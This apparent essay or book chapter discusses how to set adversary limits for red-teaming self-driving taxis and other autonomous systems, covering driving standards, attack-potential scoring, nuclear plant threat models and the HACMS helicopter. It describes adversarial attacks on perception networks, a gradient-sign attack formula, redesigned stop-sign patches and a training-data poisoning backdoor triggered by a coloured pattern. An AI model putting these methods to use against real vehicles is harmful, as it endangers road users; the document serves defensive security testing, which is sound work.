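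For a red team, this means that a rear-end collision inside the limits points to an error in the taxi's sensors, brakes or code, since the driving rule itself is sound. Passengers aren't necessarily safe, because RSS is meant to ensure only that the taxi won't cause an accident, and it might still be in many that others cause. A company that sells driving systems has an obvious interest in such a standard, though no one could promise that a taxi will never be in an accident.

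The model also sometimes assumes that other drivers will help avoid a crash. When two cars approach each other in one lane, the safe distance is based on both of them braking, with the car on the wrong side braking harder. A red team that uses a wrong-way driver who never brakes therefore breaks the limits, even though a sleeping driver would not brake either.

### What IEEE 2846 requires

The engineering association IEEE has drawn up a list of what is "reasonably foreseeable". Its standard IEEE 2846-2022, amended in 2025, defines what IEEE describes as a minimum set of reasonable assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers have to consider in their safety models. The working group's slides, *Metrics and Assumptions in Safety Assurance* (2020), give the maximum braking of a leading car as an example, so a developer has to assume some limit on how hard the car in front can brake.

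A companion document, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024), describes ways to choose values for a given context, update them as a situation develops, and check them by examining how the safety model behaves with them. Two companies could presumably both follow the standard while one assumes 6 m/s² and the other 8 m/s². The checklist mainly guards against omissions, and it gives a buyer a list of numbers to ask for.

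### Which cut-ins a car must avoid

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a person remains available to take over. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation concerns collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. In testing, this means the other drivers may do only what is reasonably foreseeable, and a resulting collision counts against the car only if it was preventable.

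The regulation uses models of a driver to decide which accidents are preventable. It provides two models for three types of motorway event, according to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication from the European Commission's research centre. If the model driver would have avoided the accident, the automated car has to avoid it too.

A simplified model with invented values illustrates this for a cut-in, where another car moves into the lane just ahead. The taxi travels at 30 m/s and the other car at a steady 20 m/s. A model driver in the taxi's place reacts after one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres during the reaction time and by another $10^2/(2 \times 7) = 7.1$ metres before the speeds match. The model driver therefore avoids a collision whenever the other car cuts in more than about 17 metres ahead. The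 red team has found a failure if the taxi hits a car that cut in at 20 metres, but not if the car cut in at 15 metres. When the other car is slower by 15 m/s instead of 10, the limit rises to about 31 metres. Testers can repeat the calculation for many gaps and speeds to work out in which cut-ins the taxi has to avoid a collision.

The map is easy to apply, but it depends on the model driver as much as RSS depends on the assumed braking. A taxi that reacts in half a second and brakes as hard as the model driver could avoid a cut-in at 13 metres, but this test would not require it to. The simplified driver also does nothing until the other car enters the lane, whereas a careful person might notice the indicator and slow down earlier.

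### The competent and careful driver in 2026

Three types of motorway event are far too few to cover what a taxi meets in a city. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, lists two instruments, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185.

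As of October 2026, neither was automatically binding. Countries have to bring a global technical regulation into their own law, as the US road safety agency, NHTSA, explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Regulation 185 was still a draft. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the contracting countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force around the end of January 2027.

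The central requirement is that the automated system drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver". Under a proposed amendment to the official guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, this driver is a general concept, and manufacturers have to explain how they apply it. They may use a model driver, a list of good driving behaviours or both, and the guidance does not favour either approach. According to a UN session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict pass/fail tests.

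This is probably unavoidable, since nobody could write a driver model for every situation in a city. But it means the manufacturer largely proposes the limits it will test its own car against. An assessor who wants to challenge the result has to challenge the numbers in the adversary model, such as the 6 m/s².

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make driverless vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The careful and competent driver is already the legal benchmark for human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The draft principles in the Department's *Automated vehicles* (2026), published on 17 June, require only equal safety. The Department argues that this is already a higher standard than the average driver, because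 the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. It also expects a stricter standard to add to the international requirements and delay the benefits of the technology. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had considered "careful and competent" too low a standard for machines.

The Department also considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. Britain has too few driverless cars to produce significant statistics, accident rates vary between types of road, and collision figures become available only after a car has been allowed onto the road. The draft instead sets out ten principles based mostly on behaviour, such as predicting hazards and adapting to the weather.

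These principles leave a red team with a lot to work out, such as how thick the fog should be when testing whether a vehicle can "adapt to the weather". Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, in *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research*, a study for the Department, note that earlier consultation and research had shown that the benchmark was not clearly defined. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. A tester could identify such drivers and put them in a simulator.

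The British consultation closed on 9 September 2026. According to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*, the Department still had to analyse the responses, and Parliament must approve the final statement before it takes effect. The trade association supports the draft but wants more guidance on how to apply it.

### Taking the numbers from traffic

Whoever sets the limits will want to know how people actually drive. IEEE (2022) accompanied its standard with a literature review of how road users move. Researchers have also fitted the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model to naturalistic driving data, recordings of ordinary people on everyday trips. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites one such study of cars following each other.

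Suppose the company records 100,000 occasions on which a car in front braked. In 100 of them, or one in a thousand, it braked harder than 6 m/s², and in two of them harder than 8. If the whole fleet follows a braking car 20,000 times a day, a car in front will brake harder than 6 m/s² about 20 times a day, and harder than 8 about once every two or three days. Most of these events won't end in a collision, because the taxi will usually have room to spare or brake harder than the worst case. Still, the company should base its limit on how often the fleet will meet such braking, and not just on a percentile.

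Two events also give only a rough estimate of how often drivers brake above 8 m/s². The true rate could plausibly be anything from once in three weeks to three times in two days. Behaviour that occurs once in a million hours has a 37% chance of not appearing in a million hours of recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject proof by mileage for the same reason, since showing that a car is a thousand times safer than human drivers would take 30 billion miles, and a change to the software would mean starting again. Traffic data remain usable after a software change because they describe how other people drive.

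The limits can also become outdated because other people react to the taxi. Drivers may cut into a 79-metre gap far more often than into the gaps human drivers leave, so cut-in rates recorded before the taxis arrived would be too low. The company has to keep recording after launch and revise the limits.

The company also needs different data for different purposes. The British draft calls for comparisons with human drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey the rules. That makes sense as the standard the taxi has to match. But if the company used the same data to limit the red team, its tests would leave out the drunk and distracted drivers the taxi will meet.

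Averages over all roads are misleading too. Hard braking is more common near the end of a queue than on an empty motorway, so a single limit will be too strict in one place or too lax in the other. Combining limits for separate quantities can also produce a case much rarer or more common than intended. If a company takes the one-in-a-thousand value for each of three independent quantities and assumes all three at once, it is preparing for one case in a billion. If the quantities share a cause, as poor grip and poor visibility do in heavy rain, the combination may be a million times more common.

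Weather records go back further than driving records. The company can also exclude ice from the operating domain and keep the taxis off the road, though it can't exclude people in the same way. But fog can set in during a trip. Under the British draft, a vehicle should recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them. The red team should therefore be free to introduce fog thicker than the taxi can drive in, and the taxi should be required to stop somewhere safe. The same rule should apply to equipment faults, such as burst tyres and failed cameras, introduced at rates taken from maintenance records.

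### Limits that are too wide or too narrow

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that ignore what a car can physically do. Some methods have other vehicles cut across the road or aggressively break traffic rules until a crash is unavoidable, and then reject a car that wasn't responsible, which the paper calls false rejection. A blue team that has to fix such "failures" can only make the car more timid. On the figures above, removing the 6 m/s² limit would cut the capacity of a motorway lane by more than half. Excessive caution also creates safety risks, since it confuses other drivers, and one respondent in Britain feared that it would provoke them into aggression.

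Limits that are too narrow produce false acceptance, in which a bad car passes. Li and colleagues test under "nominal" conditions, with no roadworks and with all other road users obeying the traffic rules. This is a fair way to compare driving programs, but a company that tested only under these conditions would not find out what its taxi does when a pedestrian crosses on red. Li and colleagues also warn against tests that are too easy, since a careful car and a reckless one behave identically if the traffic light is green and they can pass without changing speed.

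Even when the limits are well chosen, the red team has to search everywhere inside them, not only at the edge. A taxi that copes with braking at 8 m/s² may still fail at 5 m/s². Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving programs and found that, for most of them, passing a hard case did not guarantee passing an easier one.

Limits that are too wide are easier to notice than limits that are too narrow, because passengers complain about slow journeys and engineers complain about impossible tests. Overly narrow limits produce excellent test reports, and the mistake goes unnoticed until there is a crash. A company that writes its own limits also gains from narrow ones, at least in the short run. It is therefore sensible to continue the test beyond the limit and record where the taxi first fails. Within a limit of 6 m/s², the taxi must not hit the car in front. Between 6 and 8 m/s²,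 it should still brake as hard as it can, and an assessor who doubts the limit can check the results at 7 m/s².

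## Setting the limits for deliberate attackers

The company has no records of attackers to count, so it has to derive the limits for a malicious red team from what attacks require and what someone could gain from them.

### What the adversary model specifies

An adversary model for malice states the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, permitted actions, time and money. One model for the taxi might read:

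- Goal: make the taxi drive past a stop sign, or make it stop where it blocks traffic.
- Knowledge: everything the company has published and anything people can learn by watching the taxis, but no source code.
- Access: all public streets and the back seat, as a paying passenger, but not the depot.
- Actions: changes to signs, road markings and roadside objects, but no force against the car.
- Time: a month of preparation and ten minutes at the scene.
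- Money: €5,000.

The attacker's goal determines which attacks matter. Making a specific taxi fail at a specific moment to hurt a particular passenger is much harder than getting any taxi to stop in a silly place on any day for an embarrassing video.

Limiting what attackers know about a system may protect it less than its builders expect. Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a wargame about a swarm of drones that guards the perimeter of a base. The red team had incomplete knowledge of the design but still proposed 21 attacks, 11 of which the blue team had not anticipated. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded. The drones left their route to investigate anything ambiguous, so one successful attack used a distraction to draw them away from the real intruders. The game took place on paper, so the results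 are better evidence of the quality of the red team's ideas than of how real drones would have coped.

The list of permitted actions should not depend on the testers' specialities. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that attackers exploit the weakest part of a system, whether it is an AI model or ordinary software. If the taxi company hires only vision specialists, they will attack the cameras and might never try a stolen staff password.

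A company also needs rules of engagement, which state what the testers may do. These often have to be stricter than the adversary model, because testers must not endanger the public as an attacker might. If the rules forbid tampering with signs on open roads, the red team should do it on a closed track, or the test report should list it as untested. Otherwise the company would in effect be assuming that attackers won't tamper with signs either.

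Time and money are partly interchangeable, since money buys skilled help and better equipment. For software agents, the number of attempts can matter more than either.

### Scoring an attack

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, rates the difficulty of an attack by giving it points for five factors and adding them up. The total, called the attack potential, is a way to compare attacks when it isn't obvious which is harder, such as one that takes a person three months and one that takes a weekend and an expensive instrument. ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, includes nearly the same scale as one way to rate how feasible an attack is.

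The table applies the vehicle version to two attacks on the taxi. In the first, somebody alters a road sign using ordinary materials and a published design. The second targets the braking system and requires specially built equipment and confidential documents from an employee.

| Factor | Points | Altered sign | Insider attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 | 1 | 4 |
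| Skill | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the system | public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 | 0 | 7 |
| Access (window of opportunity) | unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | | 5 | 28 |

Common Criteria sorts the totals by how strong an attacker has to be: basic (0 to 9), enhanced-basic (10 to 13), moderate (14 to 19), high (20 to 24) and beyond high (25 or more). The vehicle standard sorts them by how feasible the attack is, so its labels run the other way: high (0 to 13), medium (14 to 19), low (20 to 24) and very low (25 or more). An attack with 22 points is "high" in Common Criteria and "low" in the vehicle standard, so readers can easily misread a report if they assume the wrong scale.

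Suppose the company requires the taxi to withstand every attack that scores 24 or less. The altered sign scores 5, so the taxi fails if it drives past that sign. The insider attack scores 28, so the taxi does not have to withstand it.

An attack that is outside the limits might not stay there. If the confidential documents leak onto the internet, the 7 points for knowledge drop to 0 and the total falls to 21, even though the taxi hasn't changed. Sinha and colleagues note that AI tools are also lowering the barrier to entry for cyberattacks, which would reduce the points for skill. The company therefore has to date each score and recalculate it from time to time.

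The scale is also rough. In the vehicle version, an attack that takes four weeks gets 4 points for time, and one that takes five weeks gets 17. If the other factors add 4 points, the extra week raises the total from 8 to 21 and lowers the feasibility rating from high to low. Common Criteria has more steps and gives five weeks only 7 points. In both versions, experts set the points by convention, and nobody has shown, for example, that an attack with 10 points is twice as likely as one with 20.

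The score also doesn't measure harm. Switching on the wipers gets the same score as disabling the brakes if both are equally easy, so a company that sets its limit by attack potential alone would treat the two attacks alike. The vehicle standard therefore combines feasibility with a separate rating of the damage.

### The official attacker of US nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have had to defend against a written adversary model since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, calls it the design basis threat. The model specifies the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics. The NRC tests the plants' private guards with mock assaults.

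According to *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the design basis threat does not represent the strongest possible attack. The NRC reasoned that private guards can't be expected to defend against some attacks, such as those from the air. Its regulations also exempt plants from defending against an "enemy of the United States", a provision that dates from 1967, when officials worried that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. The government is responsible for attacks of that kind, which is sensible because it leaves someone in charge of defending against attacks beyond the limit.

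After the September 11, 2001 attacks, the NRC strengthened its official attacker. The April 2003 version had more people, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. NRC staff based the number of attackers partly on the size of terrorist cells worldwide, and the agency assumed that several cells would not necessarily target the same plant.

GAO found this process generally logical and well defined but criticised two parts of it. First, the staff who assessed the threat also collected the nuclear industry's comments on their draft, and then removed certain weapons that the industry had described as prohibitively expensive to defend against or as the government's responsibility. Second, the NRC's commissioners left out two more weapons that the staff thought could plausibly be used against a plant, without explicit criteria for what a private force could reasonably be expected to handle.

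NRC officials replied that the staff's changes came from further analysis of the intelligence and of which defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. They also said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. In its formal comments, the agency offered clarifications but neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations. According to GAO's later record of the case, the agency did change its procedure so that the threat-assessment branch would give senior management its own initial assessment before handling comments from the industry.

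GAO accepted that the commissioners may consider what is reasonable to expect of private guards. It objected that nobody could tell afterwards how much of the final description of the attacker was based on evidence about terrorists and how much on the cost of stopping them. The taxi company could avoid this problem by writing one document on what attackers can plausibly do and another on which of those attacks the taxi must withstand, with a reason for each attack left out.

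Congress also intervened through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which required the NRC to consider 12 factors when it revised the threat, including modern weapons and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of a plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). An earlier Congressional Research Service report (2006) describes the revision then under way, in which the assumed attackers are willing to die, work in several teams, enter from several directions and may arrive by water. Their exact strength remains secret because publishing it would help real attackers, but the secrecy also prevents the public from judging whether the assumed attackers are strong enough.

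The design basis threat is still the standard plants must meet. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), current rules also require at least ten armed responders at a plant. This proposal, published in June 2026, would let each plant determine its own number. It would also cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock assault once every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year. The agency argues that the plants' training programmes are mature and that full exercises are the most expensive part of them. The final rule is planned for January 11, 2027, according to a schedule from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

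The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would also stop requiring guards to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. If that reading is correct, the weaker requirement would make the test easier even against an equally strong attacker. A buyer comparing two adversary models therefore has to compare the requirements too.

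### A maximum size of change

Machine learning researchers usually work with a much simpler adversary. It can change an input, such as a picture, by at most a fixed amount $\epsilon$, and its goals, access and money are left out of the model. In a common version, no brightness value may change by more than $\epsilon$, for instance 3% of the full brightness range.

One standard attack uses this allowance in a single step. Walter, Barrett and Tam (2023), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, write it as

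$$X' = X - \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, X, y_{\text{target}})\right)$$

Here $X$ is the original picture, $X'$ the altered one, and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The function $J$ measures how far the network is from giving the label the attacker wants. Its gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each brightness value would move the network closer to giving that label. The attack then raises or lowers every value by $\epsilon$ accordingly.

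A fixed $\epsilon$ makes robustness measurable. Suppose two classifiers each label 95 of 100 signs correctly. An attack limited to changes of up to 3% reduces the first to 35 correct labels and the second to 75. Another laboratory can repeat the test under the same limit, and plotting the results for several values of $\epsilon$ shows how quickly each classifier's accuracy falls as the limit increases.

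These figures are upper bounds, because a better attack might fool the second classifier on more signs. Certificates, which are proofs that no change within the limit can alter a label, give lower bounds. If certificates cover 60 of the 75 signs, the true number is between 60 and 75.

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues objected that real attackers have little reason to limit themselves to changes that people can't see. Somebody who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it.

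A limit on the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures is a poor match for what people find suspicious. Suppose a picture has 3,072 brightness values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Changing every value by 0.03 moves the picture a distance of about 1.7. A sticker that turns 100 of the values from black to white moves it by 10, about six times as far. A limit of 1.7 would therefore exclude the sticker from the test, although most drivers would take no notice of a sticker on a sign.

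The usual reply is that a precise limit permits proof. A proof that a classifier resists attack must cover a defined set of pictures. "No value changes by more than 3%" defines such a set, but "anything a passer-by would overlook" doesn't. The sensor theorem likewise needs an exact maximum number of false sensors.

Both sides have a point, since they want the limit for different purposes. A maximum change is useful for comparing classifiers and proving things about them, but it describes an attacker poorly. It excludes the sticker, and it includes pixel-by-pixel changes that hardly anybody could make without access to the camera's data. A taxi company can reasonably ask its supplier for figures based on such a limit, but it shouldn't rely on $\epsilon$ alone to define its adversary model.

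### From a fooled detector to a failing car

A car's detector, the program that finds objects in camera images, may miss a stop sign in most images and still find it often enough for the car to stop. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested how often attacks on the detector make the whole car break a rule. The team printed stop signs with attack patterns from earlier research, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four detectors found the sign at each distance. They fed these rates into a simulated car with complete software for tracking objects, planning and braking, and drove it towards the sign ten times at each of three speeds from 25 to 35 mph.

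The five attacks hid the sign from the detectors with an average success rate of about 45%, ranging from 5% to 71%. But at speeds where the car stopped properly for an ordinary sign, none of them made it cross the stop line. The attacks worked best at long range. As the car approached, the detector found the sign again before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time, about 15 metres away at 30 mph. One attack hid the sign in fewer than 10% of the images taken from 15 to 20 metres away.

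Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around the distances that determine whether the car can stop. With the new attacks, the car crossed the line in about 70% of runs on average, up from zero. The original rate was therefore zero more because the attacks were weak than because the car was robust.

It also applied only to one set of conditions, which is far too limited to support a general claim that attacks on components don't matter to the whole car. When the simulated car braked more gently and used different settings for tracking objects, one of the original attacks succeeded in up to half of the runs. In a separate test, an earlier design for a patterned T-shirt that hides pedestrians from the detector led to collisions in 47% of runs, and a redesigned version led to collisions in 82%.

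Simulations don't show whether an attack works on cars that people can buy. An earlier paper, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), claimed that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system in real driving conditions. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), which appeared at a 2025 security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues examined how general such results are. They tested four car models from popular brands on a rooftop car park at 5 mph. Not every car recognised both stop signs and speed-limit signs, so there were five pairs of car and sign. They tried three attack methods on each pair, preparing each method on two publicly available detectors, and ran each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

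The attack worked every time in two of the 30 combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

With only three runs, an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing every time, so some of the 28 might work occasionally. The test counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign to the driver, and didn't check whether a car would drive through a junction.

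The average also understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the attack and the target. Two of the six attacks worked every time, both on stop signs and against the same car model. An adversary allowed to try all six against that model will always succeed, so the results for the other three cars offer its manufacturer little reassurance.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory explains part of the low success rate. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four models still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a fake sign needs to fool the car only once. If there are ten independent moments and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, the sign stays hidden throughout only 35%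 of the time. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car at each moment succeeds 65% of the time.

This is a good reason to count success over a whole approach to a sign rather than image by image. But memory can't be the main explanation for these results, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks and the car that failed had it. Most of the attack patterns probably didn't transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software.

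### Attacks on an uncrewed boat

Walter and colleagues tested a complete machine outdoors. Their method, RED-AI, is a checklist that guides a red team through agreeing the scope, gathering information, trying attacks, reporting and retesting, in that order. They applied it to *Bauza*, an experimental uncrewed vessel of the University of Plymouth and the Royal Navy. An operator normally steers it by satellite link. If the link fails, a program that uses the front camera takes over. The program continues the mission if it detects no object ahead and stops the vessel if it does. For the riskier tests, the team put the same software on a much smaller boat and kept the throttle under manual control.

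One of the most effective attacks corrupted the program's training data. The program then behaved normally until a vessel displaying a brightly coloured pattern came into view. The program failed to recognise it as a vessel, and the boat ran into it. The position of the sun affected how well the attack worked. Water droplets and salt on the camera housing made the attack less reliable, but they also made ordinary detection worse. The attack requires access to the developers' training data, so it is within the limits only if the adversary model includes a disgruntled employee.

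The team considered a printed patch one of the most likely attacks, because an attacker only has to place it where the camera will see it. A patch hid a vessel from the program, but the team had inserted it digitally into the picture. The results with commercial cars give reason to doubt that a printed patch would work as well at sea. The vessel being tested was also an easy target, because it was a prototype with only one type of sensor feeding the program and no defences against such attacks.

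Walter and colleagues also fooled the program with small changes to individual brightness values, but judged this attack impractical. The attacker would have to alter the camera's images as they arrived, and anyone with that much access could probably take control of the vessel's computer by simpler means. Likewise, if the taxi's adversary model gives the attacker access to the camera's data, it should also include everything else the attacker could do with that access, such as sending commands to the brakes.

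## Organising the red and blue teams

Once the taxi company has written its adversary models, it has to decide who attacks the system, what they can see and what happens after they find a weakness. These decisions can affect the result as much as the limits on the adversary do.

### What the company has to decide

The red team can come from the engineers who built the taxi, another department or an outside firm. The builders already know the system and where they took shortcuts. But if they didn't think of a pedestrian carrying a mirror when they wrote the camera software, they probably won't when they attack it. Outsiders don't share the builders' assumptions and have less to lose from a bad result, though the hope of another contract may make them lenient.

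A red team that sees only what a real attacker could see gives a better estimate of how much effort an attack takes. With the source code, the same team finds more weaknesses in the same time, and its results don't depend on the code staying secret. Full access also partly makes up for the red team having only weeks when an attacker may have years. Full access therefore makes more sense for finding weaknesses, and restricted access for estimating the difficulty of an attack.

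The company should fix the length of the test in advance. A long test is expensive and can delay the launch, but if managers are free to end the test at any time, they could stop it to avoid embarrassing results.

During the attack, the blue team should normally leave the software unchanged, so that everybody knows which version the result applies to. This is a little unfair to a company whose staff would notice a real attack and respond within the hour. Such a company can freeze the software but let its control room react as usual, and record everything the control room does.

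One team also has to go last. If the blue team finishes by repairing what the red team found, nobody will have attacked the repaired version of the taxi. If the red team goes last, the test may end with unrepaired failures, but the company will at least know about them.

The simplest way to score the red team is to count the failures it finds. A better score, though harder to work out, also reflects how serious each failure is and how much effort it took to find. The blue team's score has to cover how well the system does its job as well as how safe it is.

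Finally, the company has to choose a referee. The head of the taxi project would understand the evidence fastest but has an interest in the outcome. An outsider is usually the better choice, despite needing longer to learn the system.

### The Little Bird helicopter

The best-documented contest of this kind is DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which started in 2012. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist who set up the programme while working at DARPA, writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that it had three 18-month phases and that a red team tested the vehicles at the start and after each phase. Nearly everything known about the results comes from people who funded or built the system, so it matters who makes each claim.

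Researchers and engineers from Rockwell Collins, Boeing and several partners formed the blue team for the aircraft. The red team came from two outside organisations, the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, as Bellamy (2016) reported in *DARPA Program Makes Progress With Aircraft Cyber Security Research*. The researchers developed their tools on a quadcopter, a small four-rotor hobby drone. Boeing's engineers then applied the tools to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot.

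The red team easily took over both aircraft at first. The blue team's account, Cofer, Gacek and colleagues' *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, describes the quadcopter as trivial to compromise, partly because its radio link had no encryption. The red team broke into the helicopter in less than an hour, through configuration and memory errors involving components from other suppliers. According to the case study DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune, but the red team went on to reach the flight-control computer.

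The blue team's repair relied on formal methods, which means writing software together with a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. DARPA estimates that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. Each aircraft had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for communicating with the ground. The blue team installed seL4, a small operating-system core, on the mission computer. A computer-checked proof shows that seL4 keeps programs in separate partitions and lets them communicate only through approved channels. The team put the security-critical programs in one partition and the camera software, which still ran on ordinary Linux, in another.

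Boeing changed the helicopter in stages. In the first phase, it put the existing mission software on top of seL4. In the second, it rewrote part of that software in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors, and added checks on who was giving commands. In the third, it rewrote parts of the flight-control software. Much of the old code stayed on board, which makes the method more practical for existing aircraft than starting again.

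The red team had the design documents, the source code and the results of the blue team's analyses, and its members attended design meetings. DARPA says the team had six weeks to hack the modified helicopter and failed. The testers then gave the red team access to the camera partition. Fisher says the team could run its own code there with root access (full administrator rights) but still couldn't disrupt the helicopter's operation.

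The testers made good use of limited time by assuming that an intruder had already broken into the camera and testing whether the intruder could get from there to the controls. Camera software is large and changes often, so somebody will probably find a way into it eventually. The taxi company could similarly give its red team control of the passenger entertainment screen and test whether the team can reach the brakes.

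The final flight took place on 9 February 2017, according to Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017). DARPA says that the red team again failed to leave its partition, this time with two test pilots on board, and that the pilots noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. It presents this as a sign of confidence great enough to risk the pilots' lives. But Cofer and colleagues explain that a safety pilot on the Little Bird could switch off the autonomous functions.

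Cofer and colleagues also describe the two attacks in the flight tests. One used a compromised maintenance device in a USB socket to try to spread a virus and disable the camera. The other used malicious camera software to try to change the route and send the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace. Both failed against the final version. The attacks sound like prepared demonstrations, so the flights are better evidence that the new software could fly the helicopter than that nobody could break into it. The six weeks of open-ended attack tell us more about security.

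In 2021, hackers at the DEF CON conference were allowed to attack the quadcopter. DARPA says that they failed and that nobody has hacked the system since, but it doesn't say how many people tried or for how long, so this adds little evidence. The before-and-after comparison is much more convincing. The red team had broken into the original helicopter within an hour, so incompetence is an unlikely explanation for its finding nothing later.

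### What the helicopter's proofs covered

Fisher lists three properties that the researchers proved for the whole system. The software is memory-safe, so an attacker can't exploit a program that writes outside its allotted memory. It is protected against malformed or unauthorised messages. It also acts on the authorised messages it receives.

The proofs deliberately left out several things. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft, so an attacker who steals that user's identity can crash it too. They also assumed that attackers can always jam the radio, so the blue team could require the aircraft to obey commands promptly only when nobody was jamming the link, and to follow a set procedure when the link failed. Some of the software was also unproven, including most of the tool that assembled the final system and the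 commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer. Cofer and colleagues accepted the unproven operating system because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

None of this addressed false information from the physical world. A proof that a program handles a position reading correctly doesn't show that the position is right. If somebody transmits a fake satellite-navigation signal, even perfectly secure software may steer towards the wrong place, and a taxi with flawless code may still miss a stop sign with tape on it. Protecting against this takes other measures, such as several independent sensors, and a separate red-team exercise.

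The red team's final report, quoted by Cofer and colleagues, called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack" to a degree rarely seen even in hardened systems already in service. The team found no memory corruption and no escape from a partition in the verified components. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* argues more strongly that a proof of correct software implies that nobody can hack it. The red team's wording fits the evidence better, since a thief with an authorised user's credentials wouldn't need to hack anything. DARPA acknowledges that the method takes unusual expertise, has less polished tools than ordinary methods and costs more upfront.

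### Cooperation first, attack afterwards

A red team that attends design meetings can point out a weakness while it is still easy to fix, but it may also start to think like the blue team. HACMS can't show whether this happened, because a red team could find nothing either because it had absorbed the blue team's assumptions or because the software was sound.

US military cybersecurity testing separates the search for weaknesses from the simulated attack. In a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers work openly with the people who run the system to find as many weaknesses as they can. In the adversarial assessment that follows, a red team plays an enemy who attacks the system while its users try to carry out their mission. The first stage saves the red team from using its limited time on weaknesses that testers could have found with the operators' help. The second also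 tests whether anyone notices the attack and can keep working.

In HACMS, the same red team advised on the design and then attacked it. The taxi company could use one red team this way during development and hire a second, which has never met the engineers, for the final test. The second team would add to the cost and would need time to learn the system.

DARPA has since set up SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to address the problem that HACMS left out. The programme aims to build a red team that can test military systems containing AI under realistic conditions. Such a team has to attack a system's perception as well as its code.

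### Why the red team should move last

A proof can cover every possible message to a helicopter, but nobody has a comparable proof for most programs that learn from examples. Blue teams often repair a failure in such a program by training the program on it. Experiments with the board game Go show that the next test can be misleading if the red team doesn't get to attack the retrained program.

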